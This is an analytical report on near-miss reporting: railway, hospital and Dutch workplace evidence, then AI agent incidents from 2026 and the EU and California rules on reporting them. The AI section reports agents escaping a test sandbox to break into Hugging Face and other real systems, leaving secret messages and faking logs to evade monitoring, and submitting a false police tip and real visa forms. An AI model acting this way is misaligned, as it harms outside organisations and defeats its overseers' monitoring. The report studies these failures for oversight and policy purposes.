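After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an accident were 1.53 times as high after an inadequate response as after an adequate one (confidence interval 1.25 to 1.88), and 1.75 times as high after no response (1.32 to 2.33). Odds are the number of people who had an accident divided by the number who did not, so these figures slightly overstate the difference in risk. If, hypothetically, 10% of workers with an adequate response had an accident, the risk would be about 15% after an inadequate response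 and 16% after none. The two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the study does not show that an inadequate response is better than no response.

A companion paper from an overlapping team, *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* (Yamamoto, Nagata and colleagues, 2024), used the same three categories and shows what "adequate" probably meant. The team asked whether the company or supervisor had responded "by investigating the cause or taking measures to prevent the accident". The adequate option mentioned both an investigation and better equipment. A worker whose supervisor replaced a broken guard the same afternoon, without asking why it broke, might well have chosen that option. The answers therefore cannot separate the effect of an inquiry from that of a repair.

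The workers also judged the companies' responses themselves, so a thorough investigation may be recorded as no response if nobody told the person who reported the problem. A badly run company may ignore reports and also have more accidents for other reasons, such as old machinery or too few staff. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that the researchers measured. One possible difference is safety climate, the workers' sense of how much their employer cares about safety, although *Is perception of safety climate a relevant predictor for occupational accidents?* (2018) describes widespread debate over whether it predicts accidents at all.

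Yamamoto and colleagues studied trust rather than accidents. They asked 5,071 workers who had reported near misses how often they seriously considered leaving their jobs. Compared with workers who got an adequate response, the odds of considering it at least "somewhat often" were 1.80 times as high after an inadequate response and 2.63 times as high after none. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so getting no response was clearly associated with more discontent than getting an inadequate one. But the researchers asked about the response and about leaving in a single survey, and people who already want to leave may judge their employer's response more harshly.

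### Four American railway sites

Evidence from the US railway close-call scheme is stronger because its evaluators could use the companies' own accident records. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers pilot schemes on parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, each studied for about five years. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, paid for the pilots and the evaluation.

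The scheme resembled an airline's ASAP committee more than ASRS. A worker sent a report to a neutral federal agency, which could interview the worker before removing identifying details. The report then went to a peer review team with members from the union, management and the regulator. The team looked for causes and recommended corrections, and senior managers decided which to make. The scheme protected workers from discipline for many of the events they reported.

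The evaluators could not assign railways to the scheme at random, so they compared accident rates before and after it began. At two sites they also had a comparison group. Their report identifies the sites only by number.

| Site | Measure | Before, or when use was low | After, or when use was high | Change | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments due to human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | Similar site: +9%, not statistically significant |
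| 2 | Derailments due to damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | None |
| 3 | Derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20%, not statistically significant | None |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | Areas outside the scheme: −40% |

Site 1 offers the best evidence of a benefit. It had another safety programme at the time, but derailments did not fall at the comparison site, which belonged to the same service unit and answered to the same senior manager. However, Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate, so it had more room to improve, and its rate was still higher at the end. *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012), an interim paper from the Federal Railroad Administration, probably concerns the same site. It reports a 31% increase in the number of cars moved between incidents, just short of the usual threshold for statistical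 significance, and no significant change at two comparison sites.

Derailments at Site 4 fell by almost a third, but they fell even faster in areas without the scheme. The scheme would have looked like a success without that comparison. Nobody can rule out that a wider decline also explains the results at Sites 2 and 3.

Site 4 also received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Ranney and colleagues found that some workers there seemed more interested in avoiding discipline than in describing what had happened. Managers disciplined one person over an event he had reported, and he lost six months of work. The site made few corrections, and the union took no part in making them. A large number of reports is therefore not evidence that a scheme is preventing accidents.

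### Investigation or repair?

At Site 2, much of the benefit seems to have come from repairs. A train that goes through a switch set against it can damage the switch, which can then derail the next train. Before the scheme, crews sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves to avoid punishment, and did not always do it properly. Once they were protected from discipline, they told their managers, who sent qualified people to fix it. This prevented derailments without anyone having to find out why the first train had gone through the switch. The peer review team did investigate why and proposed remedies, but it was unsure whether the remedies worked, because crews kept running through switches.

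The evaluators counted any month with at least one report of a damaged switch as high use. Low use covered almost four years before the scheme began and seven scattered months afterward. They found fewer derailments when use was high, and after adjusting for heavier snow in the later years, they estimated the reduction at close to half. But at the rate before the scheme, those seven months would have produced only five or six derailments, too few to show much about what happens when reporting lapses.

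The site's injury figures are more informative. Injuries fell by 18%, from 9.29 a month to 7.60, while the railway was making relevant corrections, such as better safety briefings before each job. Then many of the team's members left at once, and little was done for more than a year. Over that period, which included well over a hundred injuries, the monthly rate returned to roughly its old level. There was still no comparison group, and team members helped the evaluators decide which corrections could plausibly have prevented injuries. Even so, the pattern suggests that continuing to make corrections matters more than formally having a scheme.

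Site 1 provides better support for investigating causes. Its corrections included a yard camera and reflective markers that made it easier to see which way a switch was set. Choosing these required someone to study the reports, but the evaluators had no comparison site that made obvious improvements without analysis. They also rated the analysis as only fair at three of the four sites. Teams began by examining one case at a time, and they relied on the reporter's account without collecting more data. Managers complained that the recommendations did not include how common or serious a problem was, which made it hard to decide what to fund first. The sites rarely checked whether a correction had worked.

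Root-cause analysis in hospitals has similar weaknesses. Safety specialists usually call a correction strong if it changes equipment or the way work is organised, and weak if it relies on people to remember something. For example, a connector that does not fit the wrong tube is strong, while an email asking nurses to take care is weak. An investigation can identify the right cause and still lead only to a weak correction. In *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, supervisors planned some measure to prevent a recurrence in almost 90% of cases. That figure includes weak measures as well as strong ones, and some of the planned measures may never have been carried out. NHS England dropped its broad duty to investigate partly because corrections had changed little.

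Nine of the nurses interviewed for *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* doubted that reporting near misses prevented accidents. Similar errors kept happening, and nobody had told them about any follow-up, although some of their hospitals may have acted without telling them. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier research, describes the same doubts among nurses, many of whom still valued reports of events that had harmed patients.

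Hospitals cannot easily tell whether a correction has worked by waiting to see if the harm recurs. Suppose an error harms a patient about once every five years, at random. Even if the hospital changes nothing, there is an 82% chance that the error will harm nobody in the next year. But if staff also catch the same error about once a month before it reaches a patient, there is only a 5% chance of three months with no such near miss unless something has really improved. Hospitals can therefore test a correction much sooner by counting near misses than by counting accidents, although the count may fall only because staff have stopped reporting them. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, warns that reporting culture distorts simple counts.

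### Do near misses share causes with serious accidents?

Learning from near misses makes sense only if they share some causes with the accidents people want to prevent. Cooling (2017), in *Near Miss and Interventions*, says this idea became generally accepted in the early 1930s. Its best-known form is the triangle of Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in industrial insurance. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People often repeat the ratio inaccurately. Yamamoto and colleagues, for example, give 300 near misses for each minor accident, which would mean 8,700 for each major one.

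The triangle can mislead a manager who treats all near misses alike. Suppose a factory has 1,000 slips a year that hurt nobody, and each slip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. It also has 10 small leaks of flammable gas, each with a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone. (These figures are invented.) The expected number of deaths is:

Slips: 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

Leaks: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

Preventing half the slips would cut the factory's near misses by almost 50% but its expected deaths by only 25%, while preventing every leak would cut near misses by 1% and expected deaths by half. A manager who judged safety by the total number of near misses would wrongly prioritize slips. Slips and leaks also have very different ratios of near misses to deaths, so no single triangle describes the factory.

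This objection does not apply to events of the same kind. The Boston and Houston crews made the same error, and its causes could hardly depend on whether the aircraft then collided. The events may still differ in why the error did or did not lead to a collision. In Boston, an alarm and a controller prevented one, so studying Boston alone would reveal less about how those defences can fail.

In *Similarity in Predictors between Near Miss and Adverse Event among Japanese Nurses*, Tanaka, Otsubo and colleagues tested the assumption in five teaching hospitals. In November 2005, they surveyed nurses about their working conditions. Six months later, they asked how often the nurses had made errors that did and did not harm a patient. The analysis covered 1,737 nurses, about half of whom reported at least one harmful error.

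| Condition | Associated with harmless errors? | Associated with harmful errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years of experience | Yes | Yes |
| More night shifts | Yes | Yes |
| Work on an internal medicine or similar ward | Yes | Yes |
| Time pressure | Yes | Yes |
| Depression | Yes | No |
| Poor communication between staff | No | Yes |

The difference in communication could arise because colleagues who talk to one another catch errors before they reach a patient. But the association with harmful errors was only just statistically significant, and the estimates for the two kinds of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The difference in depression is clearer. Depressed nurses may make more of the kind of errors that others catch, or they may be more likely to notice and remember errors that did no harm.

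Tanaka and colleagues concluded that it makes a negligible difference whether a hospital studies near misses or harmful events, but their data do not support so strong a conclusion. They counted harm of any severity and did not record what kind of error each nurse had made, so the survey cannot show that near misses share causes with deaths. It also measured conditions that make errors more likely in general. If a tired nurse on a night shift picked up the wrong drug because two boxes looked alike, a survey about shifts would not show that the boxes contributed to the error.

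The railway results also suggest that near-miss reports are useful mainly for preventing accidents of the same kind. About a quarter of the cases that the peer review teams analysed concerned derailments or switches, and the evaluators found the most improvement in derailments. Few reports concerned injuries, and injuries fell measurably only at Site 2. Speeding was the most common subject, but the evaluators could not find a reliable measure of whether it had become less frequent.

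### A duty to investigate injuries in the Netherlands

Worker reports and company participation were voluntary in the railway scheme, and both freight railways eventually left, so it did not test a compulsory scheme. Follow-up is compulsory in aviation, chemical plants and nuclear power, but when a rule covers a whole industry, there is no similar group without the rule to compare with.

The Netherlands has come closer to testing this, though for injuries rather than near misses. Employers there must report any work accident that leads to death, permanent injury or a hospital stay. The labour inspectorate used to investigate these itself, to see whether the employer had broken the law. Since January 2023, inspectors have visited the site and secured evidence, then let many employers investigate the accident themselves. Inspectors still investigate every death and some other cases, such as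 injuries to workers under 18.

The employer must look for underlying causes as well as direct ones and write an improvement plan with a timetable. An inspector reviews the plan, and the employer gets one chance to revise it. Inspectors usually return a few months later to see what has changed. An employer who does this properly normally avoids further enforcement, which is a strong incentive to cooperate.

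EU-OSHA's *The New Dutch Approach to Investigating and Learning from Accidents* gives results from 540 return visits. By then, 84% of the companies had carried out every measure in their plans, and 39% had done more than they had promised. While 2% had failed to carry out a measure aimed at the direct cause, 9% had failed to carry out one aimed at underlying causes. Companies evidently find it easier to replace a guard than to change how they plan maintenance. Inspectors had to enforce compliance on at least one point in 11% of visits.

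These figures show that most companies will complete corrections when they know an inspector is coming back. The evaluation covered only companies whose plans the inspectors had already approved. It counted measures carried out and had no comparison group, so it does not show that accidents fell. Earlier Dutch research is more relevant to the effects of requiring companies to investigate. It found that companies that investigated their own accidents became more aware of safety and made extra improvements, particularly those that would not normally have investigated on their own initiative.

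When inspectors asked employers what had prompted the improvements, they most often cited the accident itself. About half also mentioned having done the investigation themselves. Nobody is injured in a near miss, so a duty to investigate one would have to rely more on the investigation and the inspector's return visit to motivate improvements.

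## How were the AI incidents of 2026 found and investigated?

In the second half of 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in which agents under test had acted on real websites or broken into real computer systems. Nobody died, so the cases show how events with little visible harm were discovered, but not whether a death would have led to a more thorough inquiry. Several incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months, until another company's disclosure prompted a search. In the best-documented case, staff saw early warnings but dealt with only part of the problem.

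### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to measure their hacking ability, in an environment it intended to be sealed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible.

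OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to examine their own network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes at least three earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service and put it out of action. After finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, responders took it offline and closed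 the route they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

The July outage did OpenAI minor harm, but for Hugging Face it was a near miss, much as the foam that dented Atlantis's booster was for the crew. OpenAI's staff investigated the outage within hours, but they corrected weaknesses in the software and not the agents' behaviour. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. An alert during a hacking test may also be easy to dismiss, because a successful test looks a lot like an attack.

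OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in a summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI's response after 20 July was far larger. It blocked the test entirely, locked away the model mainly responsible and stopped training it. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Part of the difference was reasonable, since the agents had now got past the repairs made in early July. But OpenAI already knew on 5 July that agents had seized control of one of its own systems, and on 20 July it learned that another company had also been a victim.

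METR and Redwood's independent 91-page analysis did not cover the earlier warnings. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but none of the three occasions when someone might have prevented it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled those occasions.

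Two of OpenAI's changes address them. The company now requires automated monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. No such monitors were running on the July tests, and OpenAI estimates that its current ones would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had needed a reason to stop the test.

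### Searches that began with another company's incident

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to begin searching its own records two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed anything.

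These incidents went beyond near misses. In the most serious one, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Yet Anthropic, at least two of the victims and the outside firm that ran the test environment had all overlooked what happened.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of test runs. Anthropic's staff found those runs in August while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. It reported this in September in an assessment of all four incidents. Anthropic might not have found the January case if it had not agreed to an outside review.

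OpenAI found more cases in its wider search. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had used strangers' accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. On 11 August the same search revealed that, almost eight weeks earlier, an agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching spending on medicines and obtained non-public files.

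OpenAI took another month to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then sent its notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails that the government tabled in parliament. The message arrived early on 10 September, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The delay was therefore partly due to the recipient, which had no quick way to recognise important messages.

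Once ministers learned of the breach, the government opened a forensic investigation and a review of its own procedures, even though the deputy prime minister described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. In November he accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting. But the government did not release the findings behind them, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such incidents. Other governments that want to adopt the recommendations therefore can't check the findings that support them.

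OpenAI appears to have become faster. Its chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026).

### A police tip and twenty visa applications

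Two of Anthropic's later disclosures come closer to true near misses. On 18 July a small Claude model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted an invented tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. According to an Anthropic report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade creating accounts and entering personal data but did not rule out filling in forms.

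The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the event on 28 September, ended the test and added a check to future tests. It told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Under the AI Incident Database's rule, this would probably count as near harm, because the safeguard that stopped the tip belonged to the police, not Anthropic. The police have not explained why their filter rejected it. The danger was small if the filter reliably catches invented tips, but if it only reacted to an odd phrase, a slightly different tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

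The other case involved a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, a model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic reported the matter to the government. Anyone who noticed the May applications would have had a chance to prevent the August ones. By August Anthropic had searched its cybersecurity tests for break-ins, but that kind of search would not cover an ordinary test in which a model submits a publicly available form.

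### Did people overlook these events because they did little harm?

The delays consist of the time before the developer noticed the event and the time it then took to tell those affected.

| Incident | Time until the developer noticed | Further time until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, from 11 July | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | 12 weeks or more for the earliest | 3 to 4 days |
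| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | 6 months or more | Told by September |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 54 days | About 30 days |
| Philadelphia police tip, 18 July | 72 days | 9 days |

Most of the lost time comes from the first part, and near-miss bias does not explain it well, because people in the experiments knew about a near miss and underestimated its danger, while the developers here mostly didn't know that anything had happened. Their misjudgement came earlier, when they decided how closely to watch the tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk, and said it generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact. A rule requiring an investigation after each report would not have helped, because there was nothing to report until somebody searched.

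The warnings at OpenAI are better evidence for the central claim, because people there knew about the events and could choose how thoroughly to investigate them. They investigated less thoroughly before another company was harmed than they did afterwards. But this is one company over two months, and people there also had much more evidence to work with when they responded later.

Other events received prompt attention although they had hurt nobody. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed problems in its own tests. KRDO reports that agents in 10 of the institute's runs had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, though the institute had no evidence of real-world harm. Both responses came after the Hugging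 Face break-in had made headlines, so the developers and testers may have been responding more to publicity than to the events themselves. It isn't clear how long the extra vigilance will last.

Anthropic published its findings only a week after it began to search, and its account turned out to be incomplete and partly wrong. OpenAI spent a month checking the Medicare case while the portal's owner knew nothing about it. A developer can be both prompt and careful by warning the victim at once and explaining the causes later, much as airlines must do under European law.

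### Why these cases cannot give a rate

It is tempting to divide the number of incidents by the number of tests. The available figures give wildly different answers:

| Search | Runs with unauthorised action | Total searched | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 | About 481 million records | 1 in 69 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 | 122 cybersecurity challenges | 1 in 12 |

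Anthropic's two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although the second search found only one more run. The first search covered hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, while the second included a huge number of records in which no such incident could have occurred. The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it counted unsanctioned actions whether or not the agents broke into anything.

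The published cases are also not a representative sample. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers. A developer that never searches its records finds nothing to disclose, so it may look safer than one that searches thoroughly. Events that did no harm are the least likely to become public, because they have no victims to notice them. The cluster of disclosures after July could therefore reflect more incidents, more searching or both.

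### What it takes to explain an agent's behaviour

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes sorting the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors are choices made in designing and developing the agent. Contextual factors are in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with malicious text that diverts it from its task. Cognitive errors are failures to understand information or make sound decisions. They come last in the chain of events and arise from the other two. The framework also applies to hazards, so it suits near misses.

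To use it, investigators need activity logs that show what the agent read, wrote and did. They also need information about the system, such as its training, its instructions, its tools and the safeguards that were switched on. The two companies' accounts contain a good deal of this:

| Kind of factor | OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic on its test incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had rewarded some cheating; monitors were not running | Safeguards against hacking were off; no single cause in training |
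| Contextual | Tasks that may have been impossible; messages from other agents | Instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access |
| Cognitive | An agent treated another agent's "go" as permission | Models explained away signs that their targets were real |

OpenAI used the logs to test one of these explanations. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. This is strong evidence that hopeless tasks contributed, and it suggests checking that a task can be solved before giving it to a persistent agent. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do this.

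Unlike air accident investigators, investigators of AI incidents can also rerun the event. Anthropic restarted its models from various points in the logs, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of them. In July, it had taken some comfort that its newest model stopped attacking a company after concluding that the target was real. When researchers reran that case, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

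The reruns corrected a second mistake. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. But in the reruns, one model kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Investigators should check a model's written reasoning against its actions, as the Houston investigators checked the pilots' memories against the tower recordings.

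The published accounts give less detail about the people involved. Ezell and colleagues' three categories cover why an agent misbehaved, but a root-cause analysis must also explain why staff missed the misbehaviour or let it continue. OpenAI reports that on-call staff allowed the June test to continue, but not what they knew or how they weighed it. Members of the US Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether logs of that traffic existed and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic's first reply did not address these questions, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

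Outside investigators may find out more. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it examine records from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. Its terms are much broader than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face inquiry, but both developers agreed voluntarily. US agencies have since issued voluntary guidance on investigating such events. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

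## What do AI laws require to be reported and investigated?

AI laws mostly require developers to report events that have already caused serious harm. Of the laws in the European Union, California and New York, only the EU's AI Act expressly requires an investigation afterwards. The main reporting duties do not cover near misses, except for one clause about deceptive models in the California and New York laws. A few less prominent provisions can also cover them.

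### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, to report every "serious incident" to a national authority. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the term means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

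Many non-fatal events meet this definition. For example, a hiring system that unlawfully rejects applicants from one ethnic group could qualify, although it injures nobody. Near misses do not meet the definition. Suppose an AI system orders a shutdown that would black out a city, and an engineer cancels the order seconds before it takes effect. The provider would not have to report this under Article 73, whereas a government would have to investigate a comparable near-collision between two airliners.

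The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably contributed to the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Article 73(6) then requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes without first telling the authorities. This is sensible, because a software update can destroy evidence. However, the company that built the system carries out the investigation, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing it and prescribes no method. Within seven days of the report, the authority must take any appropriate measures, which can include ordering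 a recall.

A separate duty in Article 20 can cover near misses. A provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities, even if no harm has occurred yet. The cancelled blackout would be good evidence of such a risk. But someone at the company first has to see the event as a sign of danger rather than as proof that the engineer's check works, and near-miss bias affects this judgment.

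The authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports. The Act gives providers no guarantee that their reports will not be used against them, so they lack a safe harbour like the one the FAA gives pilots.

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until those rules apply.

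### General-purpose models in the European Union

Different rules have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

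The Act says little about what a report should contain, but a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Developers can choose to sign it as a recognised way to show that they comply. The code has the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for different harms, and adds one of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, so the code may well cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in. Developers must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

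The code also asks for a root-cause analysis. Developers have to describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They must also report related patterns from their monitoring, and the code gives near-miss data as an example.

Near misses appear in the European rules for general-purpose models only as evidence about a serious incident that has already happened. Under a rule like this, the authorities would have learned of United's low approach to Dulles in October 1974 only as background to the crash of Flight 514.

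The Commission has published templates for reports under the Act. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission asks for little about causes at first, with questions such as "What went wrong with the system?", and leaves definite root causes to the final report. This suits an investigation that has barely begun, but open questions with little guidance may produce vague answers if no proper inquiry follows. Sidhu and colleagues also found that the questions about who was affected focus narrowly on users. That is a poor fit for the incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into organisations that were not using them.

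### California's four kinds of incident

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law recognises four kinds:

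| Kind of incident | What must have happened | Can a near miss qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm from that risk | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, unless it happened in a test designed to produce such deception |

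A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

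Because of the injury requirement, a developer whose frontier model weights are stolen need not tell the state until somebody is hurt, and the developer may never learn of the injury. The theft may therefore never become reportable, even though a report would be most useful early.

Only the fourth kind can cover an event before harm occurs, and it is narrow because the model must deceive the frontier developer itself. Suppose the agent that tried to delete customer records had also falsified a log to hide the command from the company using it. The clause would not apply unless the agent had also tried to defeat the developer's own controls or monitoring.

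Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it is not a general rule for near misses.

The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to cover the cause. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to, even if it finds the root cause. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to investigate them.

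### Promises that become duties

SB 53 does contain an indirect duty to follow up. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that commits in its framework to a root-cause analysis after every incident is therefore legally bound to do one, while a commitment only to respond appropriately leaves the attorney general little to enforce.

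Each company therefore decides how demanding its own duty will be, and it has a legal incentive to keep its framework vague. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's civil penalty for failing to do so applies only to large developers.

The provisions for employees come closer to covering near misses. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing has happened yet. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also offer these staff an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's investigation and any action it has taken. This is the statute's clearest duty to keep a reporter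 informed, and it presupposes that the company will investigate.

But the danger has to be very large. The OpenAI employees who saw agents exchanging messages in May could have relied on this protection only if they had reasonable cause to believe that there was a danger on that scale or that the company was breaking the law.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The exemption protects a company from publicity but not from penalties. SB 53 has nothing like the "use immunity" that Reynard considered essential to ASRS.

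### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The reason is clear for three of the four kinds. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe, and no known theft of weights had hurt anyone.

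Whether the incident fits the fourth kind is more debatable. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the outcome partly to an exclusion for the sort of safety test OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably does not apply.

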